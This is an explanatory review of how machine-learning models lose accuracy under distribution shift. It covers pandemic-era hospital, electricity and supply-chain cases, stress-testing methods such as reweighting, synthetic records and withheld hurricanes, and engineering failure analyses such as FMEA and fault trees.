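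In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers tested whether developers could have made their models sturdier before the pandemic. They used software to build 269 models from the Munich hospital's records up to the end of 2019. The models' average ranking score was 0.92 for patients from January to March 2020 and 0.87 for April and May. Average precision fell from 0.22 to 0.07. The death rate was about 1% in both periods, so the outcome rate can't explain this fall, although it did for the veterans' score.

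Kagerbauer and colleagues then tried giving older records less weight, using only records from the last six months of 2019, and putting all numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these precautions prevented the decline. The first two help when a relationship in the data is already drifting, but records from late 2019 contained no more information about a lockdown than records from 2014.

The 269 models are much weaker evidence than 269 separate trials, because the April and May results all depend on the same 22 deaths. If a few of those patients died unexpectedly, nearly every model would have done badly. The models had also done unusually well in January to March, when their average precision was 0.22, compared with only 0.12 on held-out records from 2014 to 2019. Part of the later drop to 0.07 may therefore have been a return to normal.

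Other hospital models performed well during the pandemic. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each of two German hospitals. They fitted the six models to records from 2018 or earlier and tested them on later years, up to 2021. No model's ranking score differed significantly between years, and there was no surge in alerts. The predicted probabilities for delirium and sepsis became less accurate, but not enough to change how useful the models would have been for clinical decisions.

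This result has two weaknesses. Some of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a medical software company, and were testing their own models. The researchers also compared whole years, and a bad April and May would largely disappear in an annual average. The Munich boosted-tree model, which dipped for two months, might have passed the same test. Still, the sepsis models at these hospitals did not cause the flood of alerts that the Epic model caused in American hospitals, so such a flood was not inevitable.

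### Electricity forecasts and the missing control group

Electricity companies forecast demand a day ahead to decide how much power to generate. When offices and factories closed, demand changed abruptly. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) reports that forecasts in New York and Florida became less accurate after people were told to stay at home. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) compares the average percentage error in each month of 2020 with that of the same month in 2019. In most American markets, errors were larger before May and then shrank, and by July the forecasts appeared more accurate than a year earlier. The paper describes the overall effect as "rather limited".

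Electricity forecasters can correct their models quickly because they learn the true demand within a day, whereas the Veterans Health Administration has to wait 90 days for an outcome. In France, electricity forecasting models had done badly since the lockdown began. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) adjusted a model's coefficients as new data arrived, which cut its errors significantly. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate how French demand would change. Forecasters elsewhere can sometimes do the same when a shock reaches another country first.

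Fresh data helps less when the situation keeps changing. Instacart attributes its availability model's errors to supply disruptions and labour shortages that made stock levels fluctuate rapidly. By the time the company learned what was on the shelves, the information could be out of date.

Comparing forecast errors with those of the year before can mislead about the pandemic's effect. California's average forecast error was considerably smaller in early 2020 than in early 2019, and *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* leaves the state out of the rest of its error analysis. Something other than the pandemic probably made California's 2019 forecasts unusually poor or its 2020 forecasts better. Similar changes may have exaggerated or hidden the pandemic's effect in other states.

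Researchers compared each model with its own past because they had no proper control group, such as the same model running in the same months in a similar place with no pandemic. This comparison can show that accuracy fell, when and by how much. A sudden fall in March 2020 after years of stability is also reasonable evidence that the pandemic was responsible. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the pandemic from that of other changes in the same months, such as a new record-keeping system. It also can't separate the effect of the disease from that of the lockdown or people's fear of hospitals.

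An explanation for a model's failure is stronger when it includes a plausible mechanism. For example, the explanation for the cancer model's failure rests on missing blood tests and low risk estimates for patients without them, as well as on when it failed. Published cases are poor evidence of how often models failed, because researchers have more reason to investigate models that caused noticeable trouble.

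### Eight supply-chain tasks under the same shock

Comparing several models under the same shock gives better evidence about what makes a model fragile. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, made this comparison using public supply-chain records. The eight tasks were to predict missing details of an order, such as its payment terms or the plant that would supply an item. Lee fitted boosted trees to records from before February 2020, and used conformal prediction to turn each prediction into a set of possible answers meant to include the correct one 90% of the time. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 to choose the size of these sets and the other half to check them, then tested the models on records from after July 2020.

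Lee repeated this 50 times for each task, changing only the random choices made during fitting. The table gives the averages. "Earlier drop" comes from a pre-pandemic comparison, with models fitted to 2018 data and tested on the second half of 2019. "Top input" is the most influential input's share of the model's total reliance on its inputs.

| Detail to predict | Possible answers | Coverage after July 2020 | Drop (points) | Earlier drop (points) | Top input |
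|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 13.7% | 77.1 | 0.0 | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 21.8% | 71.6 | 0.5 | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 12.4% | 71.2 | 2.0 | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 72.7% | 18.5 | 1.5 | 49% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 83.7% | 11.3 | 0.6 | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 81.4% | 10.6 | 1.8 | 24% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 87.0% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43% |

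If a company had used all eight models, its sales office predictions would have stayed as reliable as before, but its sets of possible payment terms would have left out the correct term six times out of seven.

Lee tried three standard tests for distribution shift, and none of them distinguished between these tasks. One test trains a second model to tell old records from new ones, and that model succeeded more than 99.9% of the time on every task. All three tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, and the size of the shift had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (0.19 at most). This is partly because the tasks draw on the same collection of orders and items, so a test that compares old and new records will give similar results for each. Such a test also doesn't account for which inputs a particular model relies on.

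The models' reliance on their top input was a much better guide to the loss of coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. Lee gives a mathematical argument for this, using an idealised model that takes a weighted average of two sets of probabilities, one based on the top input and the other on everything else. Suppose the other inputs alone would give the right answer a probability of 60%, and the top input has become so misleading that it alone would give it 0%. If the top input has 20% of the weight, the right answer still gets 48%. If it has 50%, the right answer gets only 30%, and wrong answers get the other 70%.

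The models for shipping condition and sales group relied most on the sales document number. Only 2% of these numbers occurred in both the old and the new records, so the models were relying on values that had hardly ever appeared in the old records. The model for sales office relied most on the sales organisation, and 61% of the values for that input occurred in both periods. This overlap may explain why the model did so well despite relying heavily on one input.

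On the three tasks where models lost more than 70 points, their confidence rose after July 2020 and their sets of possible answers shrank. Someone monitoring the models' uncertainty estimates would have thought they were improving.

Repairs after the event only partly worked. Refitting every quarter raised coverage by about 19 points for shipping condition and 15 for payment terms, but only from 0% to 2% for sales group. Widening the prediction sets after each miss restored much more coverage, but for sales group the sets then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful.

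Reliance on one input worked best as a warning sign with the kind of boosted trees that Lee used in the main study. The correlation was 0.67 and 0.55 with two other boosted-tree programs, 0.43 with neural networks, and 0.30 with random forests, which average many separately fitted trees. With only eight tasks, a correlation as strong as 0.67 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Lee suggests that a neural network can fail through many inputs at once, which a measure of the top input wouldn't detect.

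Eight tasks are also too few to rule out other explanations. Tasks with more possible answers lost more coverage, with a correlation of 0.74, and the supply-chain results alone can't separate the effect of the number of answers from the effect of relying on one input. Lee added eight datasets from other fields. Over all 16 tasks, the correlation between reliance and lost coverage was 0.85, and the results favoured reliance over the number of answers as the explanation. But four of the added datasets had no real shift, so coverage should have held however much the models relied on one input. Those models all happened to have low reliance, which strengthened the correlation without testing whether reliance explains the losses. Of the four added datasets with a real shift, one had high reliance and lost 82 points of coverage. The other three had low reliance. Two of them kept their coverage,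 and the third lost 16 points on average.

Lee proposes treating a model as vulnerable if its top input accounts for more than 40% of its reliance. The rule flags five of the supply-chain tasks, including sales office, which lost nothing. It also flags shipping point, where the average drop was 18.5 points but the median was 1.2, because most of the 50 models lost little and some lost a lot. Lee describes shipping point as a false alarm in one place but counts it as a real failure when scoring the rule, so either three or four of the five warnings were correct. Lee chose the 40% limit after seeing a gap in the reliance figures for these same tasks, and calls the limit exploratory.

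The most serious problem for forecasting failures is that Lee used records from February to July 2020, when the pandemic had already begun, to measure the models' reliance on their inputs. A company in January 2020 would have had only older records, and the models might have relied on their inputs differently in those. Lee's results therefore show that the measure could have given a warning in July 2020, but not whether it could have done so before the pandemic.

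A developer could have questioned the use of the document number earlier, without measuring how much the models relied on it. New orders get new numbers, so there was little reason to expect a particular number to remain useful for predicting how goods should be shipped. An ordinary backtest would have given little reason to worry, though. In the comparison from before the pandemic, coverage fell by only half a point for shipping condition and 2 points for sales group.

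## Experiments with stress tests computed from data

Lee's supply-chain models did well in an ordinary backtest on pre-pandemic records, then lost up to 77 points of coverage. To get a better warning, a developer has to make old records resemble a changed world. Researchers do this by weighting some records more heavily, searching for the change that would do the most damage, generating synthetic records, or treating the most recent records as the future. Only a few experiments have checked the results against real changes.

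### Giving past records new weights

Suppose a house-buying company has held back 1,000 past sales and recorded the size of its model's error on each. Most were modern houses, but the company expects to buy a larger share of old ones. To estimate the average error on the new mix, it weights each record by the expected share of that kind of house divided by its share of the 1,000 sales.

| Houses | Records | Average error | Old share | New share | Weight |
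|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 900 | $8,000 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Old | 100 | $20,000 | 10% | 40% | 4 |

The average error rises from $9,200 to $12,800. With only two groups, the company could have got the same answer by multiplying each group's error by its new share, as the grocer did earlier. But with a weight for every record, it can also recalculate other results, such as its total profit or the share of houses it would overvalue by $20,000. If there are too many characteristics to form groups, it can train a second model to tell a sample of new cases from the old ones and derive the weights from that model's probabilities.

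The method assumes that the 100 old houses on file are typical of the ones the company will buy, and that buyers will value them as before. It also becomes less precise as the weights become more unequal. A common rule estimates how many equally weighted records would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The answer is 500. If the company expected 90% of its houses to be old, each old house would count nine times, and the 1,000 records would be only as informative as about 123.

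Weights can also represent some changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) simulates a model that estimates whether patients have a disease, based on whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test and on the test's result. Half the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. In a hypothetical lockdown, those figures fall to 27% and 5%.

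| Patients | Share before | Share after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 73% of the sick | 27% of the sick | 0.37 |
| Sick, untested | 27% of the sick | 73% of the sick | 2.7 |
| Healthy, tested | 27% of the healthy | 5% of the healthy | 0.18 |
| Healthy, untested | 73% of the healthy | 95% of the healthy | 1.3 |

The proportion of untested patients who are sick rises from 27% to 43%. This is concept shift, but the developer can still use the old records, because they contain every combination of illness and testing and the developer has specified exactly how testing changes. If someone had thought of a fall in testing, a similar calculation in 2019 might have given some warning of how missing blood tests would affect the cancer model described earlier.

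### Searching for the most damaging shift

Thams and colleagues automate part of the choice of which change to test. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose which relations might change, such as doctors' decisions to test, and which will stay fixed, such as the effect of illness on the test result.
2. Attach an adjustable number, δ, to each relation that might change. For a yes-or-no variable, δ is added to the log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The fall in testing in the table above is a δ of −2 for sick and healthy patients alike.
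3. Set a limit on the overall size of the change, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared δs.
4. Use the old records to estimate how the model's error would change as each δ moved away from zero.
5. Find the combination of δs within the limit that gives the highest estimated error.

The fourth step uses a quadratic approximation. With a single δ, it is

error(δ) ≈ error(0) + gδ + ½hδ²

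where g is the slope at zero and h is the curvature. The slope comes from the covariance between the model's error and testing among otherwise similar patients. If the model makes larger errors on tested patients, more testing raises its average error. Suppose the error is now 10%, g is −0.5 points and h is 2 points. The formula gives 13% at δ = 2 and 15% at δ = −2, so the most damaging change of that size is a fall in testing. The simulated model behaved in much the same way. A small increase in testing helped it slightly, a large one hurt it, and a decrease did more harm than an equal increase.

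The method estimates the worst error and gives a readable description of the shift that causes it. It needs a record of every variable whose behaviour might change, and the approximation is reliable only for fairly small shifts. The limit on the shift is also important, because without it the worst case for the disease model is an unrealistic one in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones.

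Thams and colleagues tried the search on a model that classifies faces as male or female. They used computer-generated faces so that they could produce new images under any shift and measure the true accuracy. The shifts changed up to 31 numbers that controlled how often people of each sex and age were bald, wore lipstick and so on. Over 100 runs, the quadratic method found shifts that lowered accuracy from 91.2% by an average of 3.8 points, compared with 2.2 points for a direct search over reweighted records. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs. One typical shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 5% to 11% and cut the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%. This shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size.

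The direct search also overestimated the drop in accuracy. It predicted an average accuracy of 82.1% under the shifts it chose, but the true figure was 88.9%. A search for the lowest estimated accuracy tends to select shifts for which the estimate is too low by chance, and unequal weights make such errors common. The quadratic method predicted 86.3%, and the true figure was 87.4%.

When Thams and colleagues raised the size limit from 2 to 8, the average loss of accuracy grew from 3.8 points to 23. A developer who reports a worst case therefore has to report the limit too. Thams and colleagues warn that the result can create false confidence if the specified shifts leave out important real changes.

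### Generating test records

If the house-buying company had sold only ten old houses, no choice of weights could give a precise estimate for them. van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose generating artificial records instead. For example, to test a medical model on an older population, a developer would:

1. train a generator on the held-out records, so that it learns how the other facts about a patient, including the outcome, vary with age;
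2. choose a new distribution of ages, such as one with an average of 50;
3. draw ages from that distribution and have the generator fill in the rest of each record;
4. run the medical model on the artificial patients and measure its error;
5. repeat the test with larger and smaller changes in age, and with several separately trained generators.

The result is a curve of the model's error against the size of the shift, with a range that reflects how much the estimates vary between generators. In experiments by van Breugel and colleagues, these estimates were closer to the true performance than estimates from real test records alone.

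The generator has no information beyond the real records, but it can use all of them. It can learn from 1,000 sales how size and location affect prices in general, and then it needs the ten old houses only to learn how old houses differ. If old houses follow a different pattern altogether, the artificial records will be wrong. Several generators could all make the same mistake, and the range would then be narrow and misleading. The method also assumes that everything else keeps its old relation to the variable being changed, and van Breugel and colleagues exclude concept shift from its scope.

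Artificial examples can also help to predict which cases a model will handle badly. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) fitted a forecasting model to collections totalling 49,794 monthly series and measured its error on later months. They then trained a second model to predict, from features of each series such as its trend, whether the first would make a large error. Few series caused large errors, so they added artificial examples by interpolating between similar series that did. The second model could identify conditions that led to large errors. Because it is trained on past failures, however, it is better suited to finding recurring weaknesses than to anticipating a new kind of event.

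### Testing on later periods

A time-ordered backtest does not require artificial data. The developer sorts the records by date, fits the model on everything before a cut-off, tests it on the period after, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. This produces one error for each test period. These errors are a good guide to future performance only if the next change resembles the changes between past periods.

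*Beyond IID* (2026) uses the example of two people with the same card payment records to explain why the order of the payments matters. Alice wants to find fraud among past payments, so she can test her model on a random sample of them. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. If he tests on a random sample, his model will have learned from payments made later than the ones it is tested on, perhaps including others from the same wave of fraud, so the test would overstate how well the model will work in use.

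In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) ran a backtest of this kind on 1.35 million loans. They fitted a model to loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. They also tried refitting it on loans from the three years before each test year.

Developers can still let future information into a backtest by accident. If a company buys a house in November and sells it in March, a backtest with a December cut-off must leave out that sale, because nobody knew the sale price in December. Loans have the same problem, since a lender may not learn of a default until long after it makes the loan.

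*Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. A dataset's test records come from a later period if the real task is to predict the future, and from groups absent from the training data, such as new hospitals, if the task is to make predictions for new groups. The researchers compared 11 models, including three tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new table without being refitted. Tuned traditional models did better than the foundation models on the datasets with later test periods.

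Most of that gap was related to dataset size. Of the datasets with later test periods, 57% had more than 100,000 training records, compared with 8% of the rest, and foundation models did badly on large datasets of every kind. After the researchers controlled for size, testing on new groups still had a significant effect on the best foundation model's rank, but testing on later periods did not. Some of the researchers helped to build foundation models in the comparison or work for a company that develops them, so they would not have hoped to find these weaknesses.

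The benchmark ranks models on the same test records, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy each would lose if tested on later records instead of random ones. The researchers also ran random tests on two datasets that should be tested on new groups. The order of the models changed considerably, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.60 between the two kinds of test. A developer who uses the wrong test may therefore choose the wrong model and overestimate its accuracy.

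Reordering the records in a backtest that ends in 2019 cannot add a pandemic to it. But someone with a house-price model can at least cut off the training data in 2006 and test the model's forecasts against the fall in prices that followed.

### Comparing stress tests with real changes in hospitals

A stress test is more convincing if it has correctly predicted a real loss of accuracy. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (May 2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether stress tests could do this for medical images. They trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and to classify breast density into four categories in mammograms from EMBED, which has more than 290,000 images.

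The researchers trained each model on one group of images, such as X-rays from Philips scanners, and measured how its performance changed on real images from another group, such as X-rays from IDC scanners. They selected the real images so that differences in pneumonia rates, patient ages or breast density could not explain the change. Then they tried to predict the change with two kinds of stress test.

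Each ordinary test changed one property of the original images: gamma (which affects the mid-tones), contrast, brightness, sharpness or blur. The counterfactual test used a generator trained on images labelled with the scanner and, for X-rays, the patient's sex. The generator encodes what is specific to an image, swaps the label, say from Philips to IDC, and produces a new image. Ideally, this shows the same chest as the other scanner would have captured it.

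The table gives the average gap, in points on a 100-point scale, between the change each test predicted and the actual change. The X-ray figures refer to average precision, and the mammogram figures refer to the models' ability to rank images correctly.

| Real images | Five ordinary tests | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: men | 1.8–2.7 | 1.3 |
| X-rays: women | 1.7–3.7 | 1.1 |
| X-rays: IDC scanner | 3.1–8.6 | 3.2 |
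| X-rays: Philips scanner | 4.1–4.5 | 1.7 |
| X-rays: men, Philips | 1.6–2.3 | 0.3 |
| X-rays: women, Philips | 1.1–1.8 | 0.8 |
| X-rays: men, IDC | 1.3–4.4 | 0.9 |
| X-rays: women, IDC | 8.3–12.2 | 3.2 |
| Mammograms: Senograph 2000D | 3.3–4.0 | 3.1 |
| Mammograms: Lorad Selenia | 0.4–0.6 | 0.7 |
| Mammograms: Clearview CSm | 1.3–1.9 | 0.3 |

The counterfactual test was more accurate than all five ordinary tests in nine of the eleven comparisons. Blurring was very slightly more accurate for the IDC scanner, and all five ordinary tests were more accurate for the Lorad Selenia, though every error for that scanner was small.

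The ordinary tests got the direction of the change wrong for the IDC scanner. Models trained on Philips images did better on real IDC images than on Philips ones. The tests also underestimated large losses on the Philips scanner and on mammograms, and they did not reliably predict that models trained on women would do worse on men.

For X-rays, the counterfactual test predicted the right direction for every model when the scanner changed, whether or not the patient's sex changed too. When only the sex changed, it was right in 15 of 18 cases (83%). For mammograms, it was right in 26 of 27 cases (96%), but it underestimated the loss on the Senograph 2000D.

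Across the X-ray scanner tests, the changes in performance predicted by the counterfactual test had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best ordinary test. The 0.93 may overstate how well the test works, because performance rose on one scanner and fell on the other, so a test that could only tell the two scanners apart would also score well. The rank correlation, which measures whether the predicted and real changes came in the same order, was only 0.49, so the test is probably less good at showing which of several similar models will handle a change best.

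Stammel and colleagues applied each ordinary test at only one strength, and other strengths might have done better. The counterfactual test also had an important advantage because its generator had learned from images taken by the target scanner. The generator didn't need diagnoses for those images, so the method is useful to a hospital that has a new scanner but few labelled images from it. It can't be used for a scanner that doesn't exist yet. Stammel and colleagues say the method is informative about specific changes already represented in the data, and don't claim that it predicts performance under arbitrary new conditions.

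### Hurricanes withheld from training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a weather model could forecast the strongest storms when its training data included only weaker ones. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but does not appear in the records.

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours, and forecasts further ahead by repeating the step. From the records for 1979–2015, they removed every moment at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Because pressure at the centre of a tropical storm falls as the storm strengthens, this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. It also reduced the data by a quarter.

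For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, on data with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept, on data without the western Pacific's strong storms, and on data without the North Atlantic's. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, for 25 models in total, and tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were roughly Category 5, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

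The versions trained on strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started its forecasts after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hectopascals, it predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. The version trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well as the one trained on all the data, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure.

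Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem, because the version trained without strong storms scored about as well as the others on everyday weather and weaker storms, and predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms just as well.

The versions trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better there than the version trained without any strong storms. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that region's strong storms performed about as well as the version trained on all the data, apparently because it had learned from hurricanes elsewhere. All the versions had also been trained on deep low-pressure storms outside the tropics, but those storms work by a different physical mechanism and did not make up for the missing ones. Having examples with the right mechanism mattered more than having examples with similarly low pressure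 or from the same place. By analogy, a house-price model for a city where prices have never fallen might learn something useful from cities where they have, if the causes were similar.

Other developers can copy this design by removing the most extreme periods from the records, refitting the model, and testing it on the removed periods. The result shows how the model behaves beyond the data it was fitted to, if the next extreme differs from the full records in roughly the way the removed periods differ from the rest. If the model predicts a return to normal in this test, as the weather model did, its forecasts in a real crisis will probably be too optimistic.

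When the records contain no event extreme enough to remove, researchers can try to construct one. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west into the American coast in 2012. The artificial storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a storm as a test case, though it is only as realistic as the weather model that produced it.

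### How current hurricane models perform

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which they chose partly because training it took little compute. They expected newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but did not test any. Newer models have been very successful in use. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI forecasts with those of the leading European physics-based system. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physics-based system did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare.

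The US National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. That year's Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, according to the center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Melissa, struck Jamaica. A presentation by NOAA, the center's parent agency, ranks DeepMind's model as the best for Melissa's path, with accuracy equal to or slightly better than that of the official forecast. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model was again more accurate on storm paths than the official forecasts. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October it correctly predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted Louisiana.

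These successes are consistent with the withheld-storm experiment. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare, and even the version trained without strong storms predicted paths well. The models in use were also trained on many strong hurricanes, so a Category 5 storm is within the range of their training data.

A hurricane's strength remains harder to forecast than its path. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast, another DeepMind model, still tended to underestimate peak winds, especially in the earlier part of a forecast. A model can make storms too weak on average and still be more accurate than its rivals, and a hurricane researcher quoted by Meszaros counts DeepMind's model as among the best for both strength and path by the end of the 2025 season. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which physics-based models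 did better than AI on record-breaking weather. Such weather is closer to the situation Sun and colleagues created than an ordinary hurricane season is.

### Testing changes as they appear

In all the tests so far, someone chose the change in advance. In October 2026, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that companies should also test changes as they appear while the model is in use. The aim is to estimate how well the model is doing now, before the true outcomes arrive, and which problems are worth fixing.

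The main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls sharply, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a fault may have stopped the system from matching some users to their listening records, so it enters zero for people who listen as much as before. The model receives similar inputs in both cases, but the correct estimate of its performance is different.

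Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and a mixture of the two, and compared three ways to estimate the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses people who leave or wrongly flags people who stay. The first method assumes nothing has changed. The second, reweighting, assumes the mix of users has changed. The third, optimal transport, assumes only the way data is recorded has changed, and matches each new record to an old one with a known outcome. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

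| What happened | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records go missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was nearly perfect when its assumption held, but otherwise it was worse than doing nothing. Leest and colleagues therefore use the system's own logs to identify faults, and reproduce each fault in old records whose outcomes are known, before reweighting those records to match the current users. The reweighting relies only on facts that the faults haven't affected. They then run the model on the reweighted records to estimate its current performance, and run it again with one fault removed to estimate how much repairing that fault would improve it.

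In most of their comparisons, this method gave the smallest errors. When data were missing from the subscription records, for example, its estimates of accuracy were off by about 3 points on average, compared with 5 for reweighting alone and 13 for assuming no change. In a simulated run of twelve weeks, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, the system failed to find many users' profiles, but fixing this would have gained little, and an error in how it recorded payment types mattered more.

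The method missed a sharp deterioration in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. Leest and colleagues could not explain the increase, and neither the logs nor the reweighting captured its effect on the model. True outcomes took 37 days to arrive, so a real company would have gone more than a month without knowing. The other results may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that the company had identified all of them.

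A list made at the design stage omits changes that nobody thought of, and may misstate the size or combination of the others. Testing in production avoids much of this guesswork because it uses changes that actually occur, but it still depends partly on a list. Leest and colleagues provide for six types of fault, such as missing fields and out-of-date data, and a company can reproduce a fault only if it decided beforehand to log the right information.

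Production tests also come too late for some decisions. A fall in resale prices may not change the sizes, ages or locations of the houses that owners offer to a house-buying company, so a test that relies on those inputs would not detect a problem before the first disappointing sales. A test at the design stage can estimate the loss before the company buys any houses, if someone has put a fall in prices on the list of changes to test.

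## How people and language models list possible failures

A stress test can include a fall in house prices only if somebody has thought of it. Engineers have had the same problem with missiles, aircraft and power stations since at least the 1940s, and have developed several procedures for thinking of possible failures systematically.

A hypothetical 400-bed hospital illustrates how the procedures differ. Each morning, a model forecasts how many beds will be full a week later. Its developers fitted it to five years of data on admissions, planned operations and lengths of stay. Managers use the forecast to decide how many operations to schedule and how many nurses to book.

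### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part, asks how each part could fail, and traces the causes and consequences. The US armed forces made it a formal procedure in 1949, according to Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. The team gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

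risk priority number = occurrence × severity × detection

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) takes its scales from a guideline for radiotherapy clinics. Occurrence runs from 1, for a failure that happens less than 0.01% of the time, to 10, for one that happens more than 5% of the time. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. The detection score is higher for failures that are harder to notice, and a 10 means a failure has more than a 20% chance of going undetected.

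Their example is a model that helps doctors find tumours on scans. A hardware fault is rare and obvious, so it scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5. An unstable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, because it could miss a tumour without anyone noticing. The scores are only illustrative, but they show that FMEA gives more weight to failures that are hard to notice. This is useful for predictive models, which often keep producing normal-looking forecasts after the world has changed.

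The hospital's team might begin with these three failure modes:

| Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed of emergency admissions stops updating | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 |
| Patients stay longer because care homes stop accepting them | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
| A new epidemic fills the wards | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

FMEA is good at finding failures like the broken feed, because a team that checks every input in turn is unlikely to skip the dull ones. It handles the epidemic less well, because the occurrence score depends on what the team counts. A severe epidemic that begins once in thirty years begins on about one day in 11,000, which gives a score of 1. But if the epidemic spoils the forecasts for 100 days, it affects nearly 1% of all forecasts, and the team might score it 6. That would raise the product from 50 to 300 and move the epidemic to the top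 of the list. Mercolli and colleagues warn that the scores are subjective and question whether multiplying them makes sense.

Younus and colleagues describe two other weaknesses of FMEA. When a technology has no history of failures, the team has to speculate about what could go wrong. FMEA also often misses unexpected interactions between parts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed.

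A team can also start from a published catalogue of failures. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure, including distribution shift and testing under unrealistic conditions. Reading such a list would remind the hospital's staff that its patients may change, but someone would still have to think of the care homes. Siva Kumar and colleagues say that their list may be incomplete.

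### Fault trees

Analysts who draw a fault tree start from the final failure and work backwards to its causes. They join causes with an "or" if any one of them would be enough, and with an "and" if they must occur together. According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns developed the technique at Bell Labs around 1961 to evaluate the Minuteman missile's launch control system.

For the hospital, the final failure might be that a patient who needs a bed can't get one. This happens if the forecast is too low *and* managers can't open extra beds in time. The forecast is too low if more patients arrive than expected, *or* patients stay longer, *or* the data are wrong.

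Mercolli and colleagues use a similar "and" in their tree, where a wrong model output leads to a wrong prescription only if the doctors also miss it. They conclude that a clinic can safely use an unreliable model if its staff catch the errors, but they advise against depending on a single check.

Requiring two failures to occur together before a system breaks down gives less protection when one event can cause both, as with the cost shocks described earlier. An epidemic, for instance, fills the wards and keeps nurses at home.

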